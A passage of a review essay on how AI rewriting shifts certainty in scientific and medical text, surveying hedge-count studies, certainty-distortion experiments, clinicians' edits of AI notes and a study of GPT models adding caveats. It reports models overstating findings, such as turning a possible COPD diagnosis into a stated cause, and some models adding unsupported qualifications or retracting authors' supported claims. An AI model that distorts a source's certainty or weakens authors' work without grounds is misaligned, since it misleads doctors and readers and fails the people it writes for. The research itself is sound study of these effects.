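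These errors do not create a false trend if their share of the hits stays constant. If 20% of the hits are not really hedges in both periods, the rate is wrong in both, but the percentage fall is right. The trend becomes unreliable if that share changes, for example because more papers are about recommender systems. Hyland and Jiang checked every hit by hand in a smaller set of papers, which nobody could do for hundreds of thousands of abstracts. But checking a few hundred hits from each period would show whether the error rate had changed.

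Fixed word lists also miss substitutions. The SciZoom and civil engineering lists include "potentially" but not "potential". Kobak and colleagues found "potential" in 52 more biomedical abstracts per thousand than expected. SciZoom's hedge count fell by about 76 per thousand abstracts. If machine-learning authors took up "potential" to the same extent, and often used it to weaken a claim, it could offset much of that fall. Hubarava and Ineichen found "potential" far above its old trend in AI abstracts in 2023–24. But not every use is a hedge. For example, "this method has great potential" is closer to advertising.

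The same thing can happen among assertive words. SciZoom's list includes "show", "establish", "confirm" and "demonstrate". Bekkerman and colleagues found "show" among the five words that declined most. "Establish" and "confirm" both surged, and "demonstrate" had one of the three largest increases in the civil engineering abstracts in 2025. Replacing "our results show" with "our results establish" makes a claim stronger but leaves the total unchanged, so SciZoom's flat total could hide a real rise in certainty.

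Authors can also limit a claim without a hedge. "In a simulation of one bridge, the new joint reduced vibration" contains no word from any of these lists, but it limits the claim to one simulated bridge. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers, the revisions contained more negations and more adverbial clauses, such as "when traffic is light". They interpret this as a preference for more qualified sentences. If an edit replaces "may reduce vibration" with "reduces vibration when traffic is light", a lexicon count shows one fewer hedge, but the new sentence may describe the evidence better.

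Researchers also disagree about which words count as hedges and boosters. Puy and colleagues, who studied older abstracts, had ChatGPT draft a list, then removed unclear words and added others from similar studies. They counted "few" and "opinion" as hedges and "important" and "accurate" as boosters. None of those four words is on the SciZoom or civil engineering lists.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes two collections, BioScope and CoNLL-2010, that mark words of uncertainty and the part of the sentence each one covers. In "the valve may leak, and it costs half as much", the doubt applies to the leak, not the price. Researchers can use such collections to train software that judges whole sentences, which is a better tool than matching words. Even then, as the paper points out, confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated. That requires comparing the claim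 with the evidence, and none of the three hedge counts included that comparison.

### Whether AI caused the fall

Jang and colleagues found that researchers used fewer hedges but not more assertive words. They reason that bolder research norms would have produced both changes, and conclude that the pattern is consistent with assistants removing expressions of doubt.

The history of hedging weakens this argument. Yang and Guo found that physicists and mechanical engineers cut their hedges sharply while keeping nearly all their boosters, in the decades before AI assistants existed. Jang and colleagues attribute this same pattern to assistants. The flat total is also weak evidence that writers stayed equally assertive, because stronger verbs may have replaced weaker ones within the list.

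Any fall in hedging since ChatGPT has to be measured against the earlier trend in the same field and the same section of the paper. Hedging was declining in many fields before 2022, but not in all. *The rise of promotional rhetoric in the Discussion Sections* found that hedges in one interdisciplinary field's discussion sections rose by 45% between 1980–81 and 2020–21, and boosters by 59%.

Hubarava and Ineichen also tried earlier break points, known as placebo dates, but these offer only a partial check because the reported results cover five features, and hedging is not among them. One of the five was the word "moreover", whose trend in AI abstracts turned down by 1.54 at the real date. With false dates of January 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, the change was −0.17, −0.21, −0.48 and −0.85. A date almost two years too early therefore still produces more than half of the effect, partly because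 the data after it include the years after the real date. A cleaner test for hedges would apply false dates only to data that end before November 2022.

The mix of papers has also changed. The number of NeurIPS papers in SciZoom nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Qiu and colleagues found that abstracts in applied areas such as computer vision make bolder claims than those in theoretical areas such as kernel methods. If applied areas grew fastest, the average abstract would become bolder even if no author changed their style.

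The mix of authors has changed too, and the effect is harder to predict. In materials science, native Chinese speakers hedged more than native English speakers, but Thelwall cites a comparison in which native Vietnamese speakers hedged less. Counting hedges in papers by the same authors before and after 2022 would remove much of this uncertainty.

In SciZoom, hedges at ICLR fell by 20.7% in the later period, which covers 2024 and 2025. In Qiu and colleagues' sample from the same conference and years, the estimated share of AI-modified text was 20.9% in the boldest group and lower in the others, so the average was below 20.9%. If the assisted text would otherwise have contained as many hedges as the rest, assistants would have had to remove practically all of them to cause the whole fall.

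That is implausible, so either one of the numbers must be misleading or something else contributed. The estimated share of AI text may well be too low. It comes from the mixture method, which has given very different answers for similar papers and can miss light editing. If assistants had edited half of the text, they would need to remove only about four in ten hedges from it to explain the decline.

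AI drafting probably accounts for part of the decline in hedging. In civil engineering, the decline is concentrated in abstracts with AI marker words, and in machine learning, the abstracts that make the boldest claims show the most signs of AI text. But the studies do not establish how much of the decline is due to AI drafting, and the near-zero gap for AI preprints in 2023–24 is a reason to doubt that the effect was large at first.

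### Why medicine might differ

Low use of AI assistants is a weak explanation for the upturn in medicine, since Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that more than half of biomedical abstracts had AI help in 2025.

The baseline may be a better explanation for the result in medicine. Hubarava and Ineichen's medical abstracts come from medRxiv, a preprint site whose records begin in June 2019. That leaves 41 months before ChatGPT, compared with 94 for the other three fields, and most of the 41 fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. If hedging declined between 2020 and 2022 as researchers learned more about the virus, the model would project a continued decline, and a return to normal hedging would look like a rise. The short history also leaves only one of the four placebo dates, January 2021, available for medicine.

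Another possibility is that assistants add stock sentences containing hedges. Many medical abstracts end by interpreting the results, with phrases such as "these findings suggest". The trend for "finding" turned up more strongly in medicine than in the other three fields, and medicine was the only field in which "underscore" showed a significant upturn. "These findings suggest" would add a hedge and "these findings underscore" would add emphasis, which would fit the otherwise puzzling result that hedges, certainty terms and emphasis markers all increased relative to their old trends in medicine. But Hubarava and Ineichen counted the words separately, so it is a guess that these phrases became more common.

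Medical authors may also be keeping or restoring hedges that an AI assistant removes. In Thelwall's sample, claims in the healthcare journal were weaker than those in the mathematics and electronics journals, and nearly all its articles hedged. Reviewers may ask for caution, although preprints often appear before review.

Researchers could test the baseline explanation by counting hedges in PubMed abstracts, which go back decades. If hedging in those medical abstracts is also above its long-term trend, the pandemic is unlikely to be the reason.

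## How rewriting by AI raises the certainty of a claim

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models reword scientific findings and chest X-ray reports, then compared each version with its original.

In one of the X-ray reports, a radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition, as one of several possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the sentence with COPD as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating COPD before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis.

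### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the likelihood that a model fails to preserve the source's degree of certainty when it rephrases a text. If *c* is a text's expressed certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one text is

*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

and certainty distortion is the share of texts for which *δ* is not zero. The measure counts falls in certainty as well as certainty inflation. A model that strengthened half of all claims and weakened the other half would leave the average unchanged but misreport every claim.

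Researchers cannot observe *c* directly. Some have trained classifiers to score one text at a time, but the scores bunch together near the top. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore compared texts in pairs. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the source and the rewrite, labelled only as A and B, and asked it to judge on a five-point scale which one stated its main finding more confidently. The model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted a pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts.

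The team first tested an early version of the judge on pairs whose certainty they had altered or kept the same. The judge recognised 99 of 100 weakened claims and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It also found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so part of any distortion rate is probably noise.

They then asked 129 American adults with degrees to compare 20 pairs each, from a set of 240. These annotators agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's view at least as well as one more person would, but for many pairs readers disagree about which text sounds more certain.

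### Scientific findings and X-ray reports

The team tested five models on 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. Each model paraphrased every sentence. It also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the judge found that certainty had risen or fallen.

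| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes are slight. Counting only the pairs that the judge rated "clearly" different lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. On this stricter count, four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

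Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, for both scientific findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it in the X-ray sentences but was roughly balanced on the scientific findings. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced on the findings and weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

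The five models also raised certainty more often when writing news than when paraphrasing. When they paraphrased scientific findings, they raised certainty in 26.7% of cases on average and lowered it in 23.9%. When they wrote news, the figures were 39.7% and 24.6%. In one source sentence, scientists wrote that their studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Three of the five models began their news versions by saying that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Paraphrases sometimes overstated findings too. Where a source said that certain factors "appear to be" significant in doctors' antibiotic decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the hedge and wrote that there "is" an influence.

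Shortening explains some of the increase in certainty, since hedges are easy to cut. But several models also raised certainty in about 45–55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models distorted the scientific findings more than the X-ray sentences because they had seen similar scientific claims in training and fell back on familiar wording, whereas they had no such training data about an individual patient. The prompts may also have contributed. Models were told to avoid copying phrases from the source when paraphrasing findings, which pushes them to replace its hedges, but not when paraphrasing single X-ray sentences. The team also tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe, and found almost no relationship between a model's belief in a claim and how it changed the wording.

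### Larger models and whole documents

Most of the five models are small, low-cost versions of their families (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so the team also ran larger versions on two of the tasks. The table shows the percentages of all outputs in which certainty rose and in which it fell. The figures for falls are the total minus the rises.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
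|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models inflated news claims less, but Opus 4.7 still did so in almost a third of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than the smaller Gemini model. The full GPT-5.4 weakened news claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which fits the added caution that *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* reports for recent GPT models. But almost all of its changes to X-ray sentences made them more certain. Whether an assistant makes a claim sound more certain therefore depends on the model and the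 task.

The judge is a GPT model and might favour writing by GPT models. To check for this, the team repeated the comparison with a classifier trained on older data, which ranked the GPT models in the same order.

Researchers more often ask an assistant to rework a whole passage than a single sentence, so the team also tested whole abstracts. It took 500 from 2020, before ChatGPT, and had the five original models rephrase each one and summarise it in a sentence. The judge then matched the claims in the two versions and compared them. Between 15% and 25% of claims changed in certainty, and rises were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as falls. In full sets of X-ray findings, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. The abstract test is the closest of the team's tests to academic editing, and its result agrees in direction with the fall in hedging that Jang and colleagues found in machine-learning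 abstracts. However, the team has not checked the document-level judge against human readers, and a one-sentence summary leaves little room for hedges.

### Five paraphrases in a row

AI may rewrite a claim several times, for example when an author uses it to polish a draft and a press officer then uses it to summarise the paper. To simulate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

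Almost all the distortion of scientific findings came in the first round of paraphrasing, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it weakened stayed about the same. In one chain, the wording about a small build-up of fluid around the lungs went from "there could be" to "may be present" and finally "are present". Each change looks minor enough that an editor who saw only the latest two versions might accept every one.

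The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues think this may be why inflation continued, since a model had more doubt to remove in each round, but they did not test this. The experiment is also a severe case because each paraphrase started from the previous one, while an author who still had the original could restore what the model had dropped.

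### Claims that grow broader

A summary can keep its hedges and still overstate a result by making it apply to more people or situations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes:

- **Dropping the limits on who was studied.** "Three-quarters of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
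- **Moving from past to present tense.** "The drug reduced pain" in one trial becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- **Turning a result into advice.** "The diet lowered blood pressure" becomes "doctors should recommend the diet".

One study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. An abstract they summarised reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were having certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

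Peters and Chin-Yee compared how often AI summaries and the original texts contained a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. When they asked ChatGPT-4o for a plain summary of each, 65 of its summaries did, an excess of 45 percentage points. Across the prompts they tried, the excess was 45–60 points for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73 in all but one case for Llama 3.3 70B, and 26–67 for DeepSeek. Claude models ranged from one point below the originals to 20 above. Most of the newer models did worse than those from 2023 and early 2024.

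The study also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared is smaller, because odds rise faster than percentages. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68% of the AI summaries would have, a little over twice as many.

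Some of the changes are ordinary summary style. For the four older models, the number of summaries that moved from past to present tense equals the total number of new overgeneralisations under every prompt. Each overgeneralisation therefore seems to have involved a change of tense, and many writers use the present tense in summaries without meaning to claim more. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original as the standard and did not judge whether the broader claim was justified.

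The experiments by Belem and colleagues come closest to a retest on newer models, though they measure certainty, not scope. They do not support a general preference for Claude, which Peters and Chin-Yee recommended for summarising science. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21% of the claims in the 2020 abstracts, more than GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.3 70B did. *Generics in science communication*, a later survey, found that models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, rated scientific conclusions and broad statements higher than laypeople or experts did, which may be one reason models write such statements so freely.

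Both teams also suspect post-training as a cause. Human raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident and useful, so a model tuned on their ratings may learn to leave out expressions of doubt. Belem and colleagues cite an earlier study of question answering in which a preference for expressions of certainty emerged after post-training, but that study did not test rewriting.

### Press officers and journalists

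People exaggerated research without AI help. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, the researchers rated the main claim on a scale of causal strength. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" scores lower than "can increase", which scores lower than "increases". A press release counted as exaggerated if its claim scored higher than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion.

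By that test, 33% of the relevant releases exaggerated a causal claim, and 40% gave more direct advice than the paper. Of the releases about research on animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the results to people. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the release. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, researchers have found the same link between releases and news for Dutch universities.

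Universities gained little or no extra coverage by exaggerating. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found lower rates of exaggeration in releases from leading journals, 21% for causal claims and 23% for advice, and again found no evidence that exaggeration attracted more coverage. Only about one release in seven included a caveat about its causal claim or advice. Releases with caveats were no less likely to make the news, and the resulting stories were much more likely to include caveats. A press officer who restores a caveat that an AI assistant removed is therefore unlikely to lose coverage.

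Press officers can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that press releases made fewer such claims after the 2014 study, which its authors had discussed with press teams.

Belem and colleagues compared the models' rewrites with news versions of the scientific findings that journalists had published. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the journalists' versions, against 44–75% for the models. This suggests that the models were not just reproducing the average journalist's habits. But the comparison is loose, because the journalists had not received the same instructions and may have had the full paper or an interview to draw on, which could justify more certainty than a single sentence from the paper.

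An AI rewrite that keeps a paper's level of certainty also keeps any overstatement in it. Reviewers examined the 50 health studies shared most online and judged that 34% of the papers, and 48% of the media articles about them, overstated the evidence for a causal effect.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Some hospitals now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician then edits and signs. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and signed versions of 62,811 note sections from two such systems at University of California Health. They searched for 536 terms and labelled each as expressing certainty, uncertainty or neither.

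Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 in the sentences they reworded. Their edits introduced hedging into the reworded text of 4,803 sections and removed all hedging from the reworded text of 3,135. The most common swap, made 71 times, was "likely" for "possibly". The reverse swap happened at most 19 times, since it is not among the ten most common.

The increase in hedges partly reflects longer text. Reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Those averages imply about 29 hedges per 1,000 words before editing and 30 after, so density barely changed. Added text will also usually score as more doubtful on the study's measure of direction, because 386 of the listed terms mark uncertainty and only 46 mark certainty. The list includes "or" and "if", and replacing "or" with "if" was the second most common swap. The shift from "likely" to "possibly" is better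 evidence that clinicians made some drafts more cautious.

Zhou and colleagues found no hedging-related replacement in 89.54% of sections. Many sections contained no reworded sentence, and clinicians made larger changes by deleting 216,199 whole sentences and inserting 165,939, so the 89.54% figure does not measure how often they overlooked overconfident wording. The inserted sentences contained 77,981 hedges, but the study does not report how many the deleted ones contained. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the drafts with the consultations, so we cannot tell how many drafts stated a diagnosis too firmly.

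The study shows that people correct certainty in both directions. Clinicians made the reworded text more uncertain in 5.5% of sections and more certain in 4.0%. Dermatologists and rheumatologists shifted the text furthest towards doubt, while urologists and endocrinologists shifted it towards certainty on average. The shift towards doubt was also stronger for one system's drafts than for the other's. A single instruction to hedge more would therefore not suit every department.

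Clinicians have a stronger reason to correct a draft than the volunteers in the political writing study, who edited only 23% of their AI paragraphs, because clinicians have met the patient and sign the note. But some of their hedges may protect them more than they inform the reader. In earlier interviews, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Comparing the edits with the patients' eventual diagnoses would help show which of the added hedges were justified.

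### Keeping the source's certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the certainty of the original claim. Belem and colleagues added this instruction to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings, along with instructions to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything. With all three, the share of rewrites that changed a finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instructions about meaning and invention reduced increases and decreases in certainty alike. Only the certainty instruction made the two roughly equal, with increases dropping to 19.4% in paraphrases. The prompts removed most of the bias towards confidence, but about four in ten rewrites still differed from the source in certainty.

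General appeals for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. DeepSeek's excess on the medical abstracts rose from 26 to 67 points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. More specific instructions may work better. The prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has a rule on "hedging fidelity", which tells the model to write "may be associated with", not "causes", when the source is tentative. Another rule tells it to preserve numbers and their margins of error.

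Studies of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, have reached contradictory results. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend a low setting. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose by 9–20% at 0, mostly because models strengthened more claims. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so a low temperature may keep a claim narrow while making it sound more certain.

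A more thorough approach is to compare each rewrite with its source and reject any version that changes the certainty. Belem and colleagues propose this but did not test it. Its accuracy would depend on the judge, which sometimes finds differences between equally certain texts. An office could still use the judge to flag sentences for a person to check, since a false alarm would take only a few seconds to read.

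Other researchers have tried to match wording to a numerical confidence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start from a model's answer to a factual question and proceed in four steps:

1. Several models estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, given its wording.
2. A formula adjusts that estimate, using earlier questions for which the researchers know whether the model was right.
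3. A program searches a prepared list for hedging phrases whose usual strength is closest to the adjusted figure.
4. A model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

The formula in the second step is

*m*′ = *σ*(*w* · logit(*m*) + *b*)

The average estimate is *m*, and the adjusted estimate is *m*′. The logit of *m* is the logarithm of *m* / (1 − *m*), and *σ* converts a logit back to a probability. The researchers fit *w* and *b* to the earlier questions. Suppose a model's answer sounds 90% sure (*m* = 0.9) and the fit gives *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.4. The adjusted confidence *m*′ is then *σ*(0.5 × logit(0.9) − 0.4), or about 67%, and the rewrite might replace "certainly" with "probably".

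The researchers tested this method on five open-weight models and three question sets. It improved the match between expressed confidence and actual accuracy by up to 58% when the test questions were of the same kind as those used to fit the formula. A measure of how much the truth would surprise a reader improved by up to 66%.

The method needs questions with known answers, which a researcher reporting a new result does not have. It also adjusts wording to match how often the model is right, while an editor wants the wording to match the author's evidence. But the last two steps would work with any target. An IPCC author who has judged an outcome 70% likely already has the figure, and the panel's table gives the word for it, "likely". A program could then check that this word, or one of equal strength, is still there after each round of editing.

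## Caution that AI adds without evidence

An assistant can also add doubt that nothing in the material supports. The computer scientists who developed ACML, a method that lets cooperating AI agents send each other fewer messages, wrote, "The results imply that ACML is a general model". When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to revise the paragraph to hold up under peer review, it replaced this claim with a statement that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

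The example comes from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, which defines defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the writer had. A model can do this by adding unsupported qualifications or by backing away from a claim the authors made.

### What the study counted

The team took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers, all first posted online before ChatGPT's release. The paragraphs described what was new, listed the paper's contributions, analysed results or discussed their implications. Each model received only a paragraph, a sentence saying which part of the paper it came from, and an instruction to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review" at a leading conference.

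Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each sentence of the rewrite with the original paragraph, without knowing who had written it. Three kinds of sentence counted as ungrounded qualifications:

- A statement of what the results do not show, such as the new sentence about ACML.
- A doubt that the original does not raise, such as "confirming this would require controlled ablations" (experiments that remove one component at a time).
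- A vague limit on scope. GPT-5.5 began one summary with "Across the evaluated configurations", without naming them.

Limitations already in the original did not count, nor did limits that named particular datasets. To test the coder, the team planted sentences of known type in the authors' paragraphs. The coder caught 97% of 308 planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of 133 planted claims and genuine limitations.

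The coder also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded how each rewrite treated them. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the rewrite presents the original version as false or not shown.

### Twelve models, one request

The table gives the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words when the models were asked only to polish the paragraph and when they were asked to make it hold up under review. The last two columns give the share of the authors' claims that the models softened or retracted in response to the review request.

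| Writer | Polish | Hold up under review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
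| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The authors wrote about one unsupported qualification every 2,500 words, and GPT-6 Astra wrote one every 106. Most of its additions stated what the results do not show. They appeared in almost every paragraph of result analysis it rewrote, and in about 40% of those paragraphs it retracted at least one claim.

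Softening increased gradually across the GPT versions, but frequent retraction appeared only with GPT-6 Astra. The Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no qualifications. Grok 4.7 came close to GPT-5.5, mainly because of its discussion paragraphs, so the pattern is not limited to OpenAI's models.

From GPT-5.1 on, the GPT models used high reasoning effort, which lets a model work longer before it answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. The difference in settings cannot explain the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, since all of those versions used the same setting. In a later experiment with a similar prompt, Opus 5.5 used extended thinking and added 0.11 qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra.

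The team also asked the models to write paragraphs from scratch for 16 of the papers, using a sheet that listed the method and every result, including those where a rival method won, but none of the authors' interpretations. The prompt did not mention review. GPT-6 Astra still added 0.98 qualifications per 100 words to discussion paragraphs, and every discussion paragraph it wrote contained at least one. No other model added more than 0.22 per 100 words to any type of paragraph. For most models, then, the added caution depended on being asked to defend an existing text.

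### How the request changes the result

The team varied the wording of a request to find out which part of it matters. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra treated the authors' claims under nine requests, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison. The team did not report claim changes for Opus 5.5 under two of the nine requests.

| Request | GPT-6 Astra: softened | GPT-6 Astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened |
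|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Polish it for a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% | 7% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% | 14% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% |
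| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% | 15% |

No model added ungrounded qualifications when asked to polish a text, even when the prompt named a leading conference. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect, although the stakes for the author are the same.

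The team had suspected that GPT models write for an imagined reviewer, but this is only part of the explanation. The request for scientific accuracy didn't mention a reviewer, yet GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many qualifications in response to it as it did for the peer review request. Any request to check the claims seems to be enough to produce qualifications, and naming a reviewer's concerns produces more.

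However, the models had little means of checking claims, since they saw one paragraph and had to return only a revised version. If a claim's support was elsewhere in the paper, a model could either leave the claim alone or qualify it. An author who uploads the whole paper might get fewer unsupported qualifications, but the study did not test this.

The effect grew when the models responded to actual criticism. Each model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a reviewer would, revised the paragraph to address them, and repeated the process twice. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3% and GPT-5.5 10.8%, but Claude Opus 5.5 only 1.2%. One revision changed "this network has better stability properties" to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

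The procedure is partly responsible for this result. The prompt ruled out new experiments, results and citations, which left few ways to answer a reviewer except by claiming less. But Opus 5.5 worked under the same rules and rarely retracted anything. By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length, and 30% of the authors' claims had disappeared entirely from GPT-6 Astra's versions, some because the model had rewritten the passage as definitions and statements of scope.

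### Checking the rewrites against the full papers

A qualification that the paragraph doesn't support can still be right, because the authors may have overstated their results. To find out how often this happened, two PhD students independently compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. From the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, they judged all 46 claims that the AI coder had marked as retracted, plus 12 that it had marked as kept or softened.

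Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted, including all 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper. They also agreed that 10 were unnecessary, including all four changes to claims that both considered supported. They were more divided on the other changes, which mostly concerned explanations of why a result had occurred.

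GPT-6 Astra was justified in withdrawing a claim about a method for showing which words a language model relies on. The method's developers had explained a result on short sentences by saying that important words are easier to find in simpler texts. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons did not separate the effect of length from other differences between the datasets, and the paper never separates them. It also made an unjustified change to a claim about plain-language summaries of research. It wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but the paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified the text more.

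The students found far fewer retractions than the AI coder did. The two agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and that 13 of those were warranted and one was unnecessary. Counting only those 18 would lower GPT-6 Astra's retraction rate for this request from 9.5% to about 4%. Two other AI models that repeated part of the coding found more retractions than the original coder, mostly because they disagreed about where weakening a claim becomes retracting it. All the AI coders ranked GPT-6 Astra highest, so that ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

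The students also judged 60 added qualifications, 36 from GPT-6 Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A redundant qualification told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. This standard is demanding because the students were computer scientists who had the whole paper. A journalist who reads only the discussion might learn something from a caveat the students found redundant.

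GPT-6 Astra was therefore mostly justified when it backed away from claims, but most of the caveats it added were unjustified. Rejecting all its changes would restore some overstated claims, while accepting them all would clutter the paper and lose a few claims that the evidence supported.

### AI reviewers and human readers

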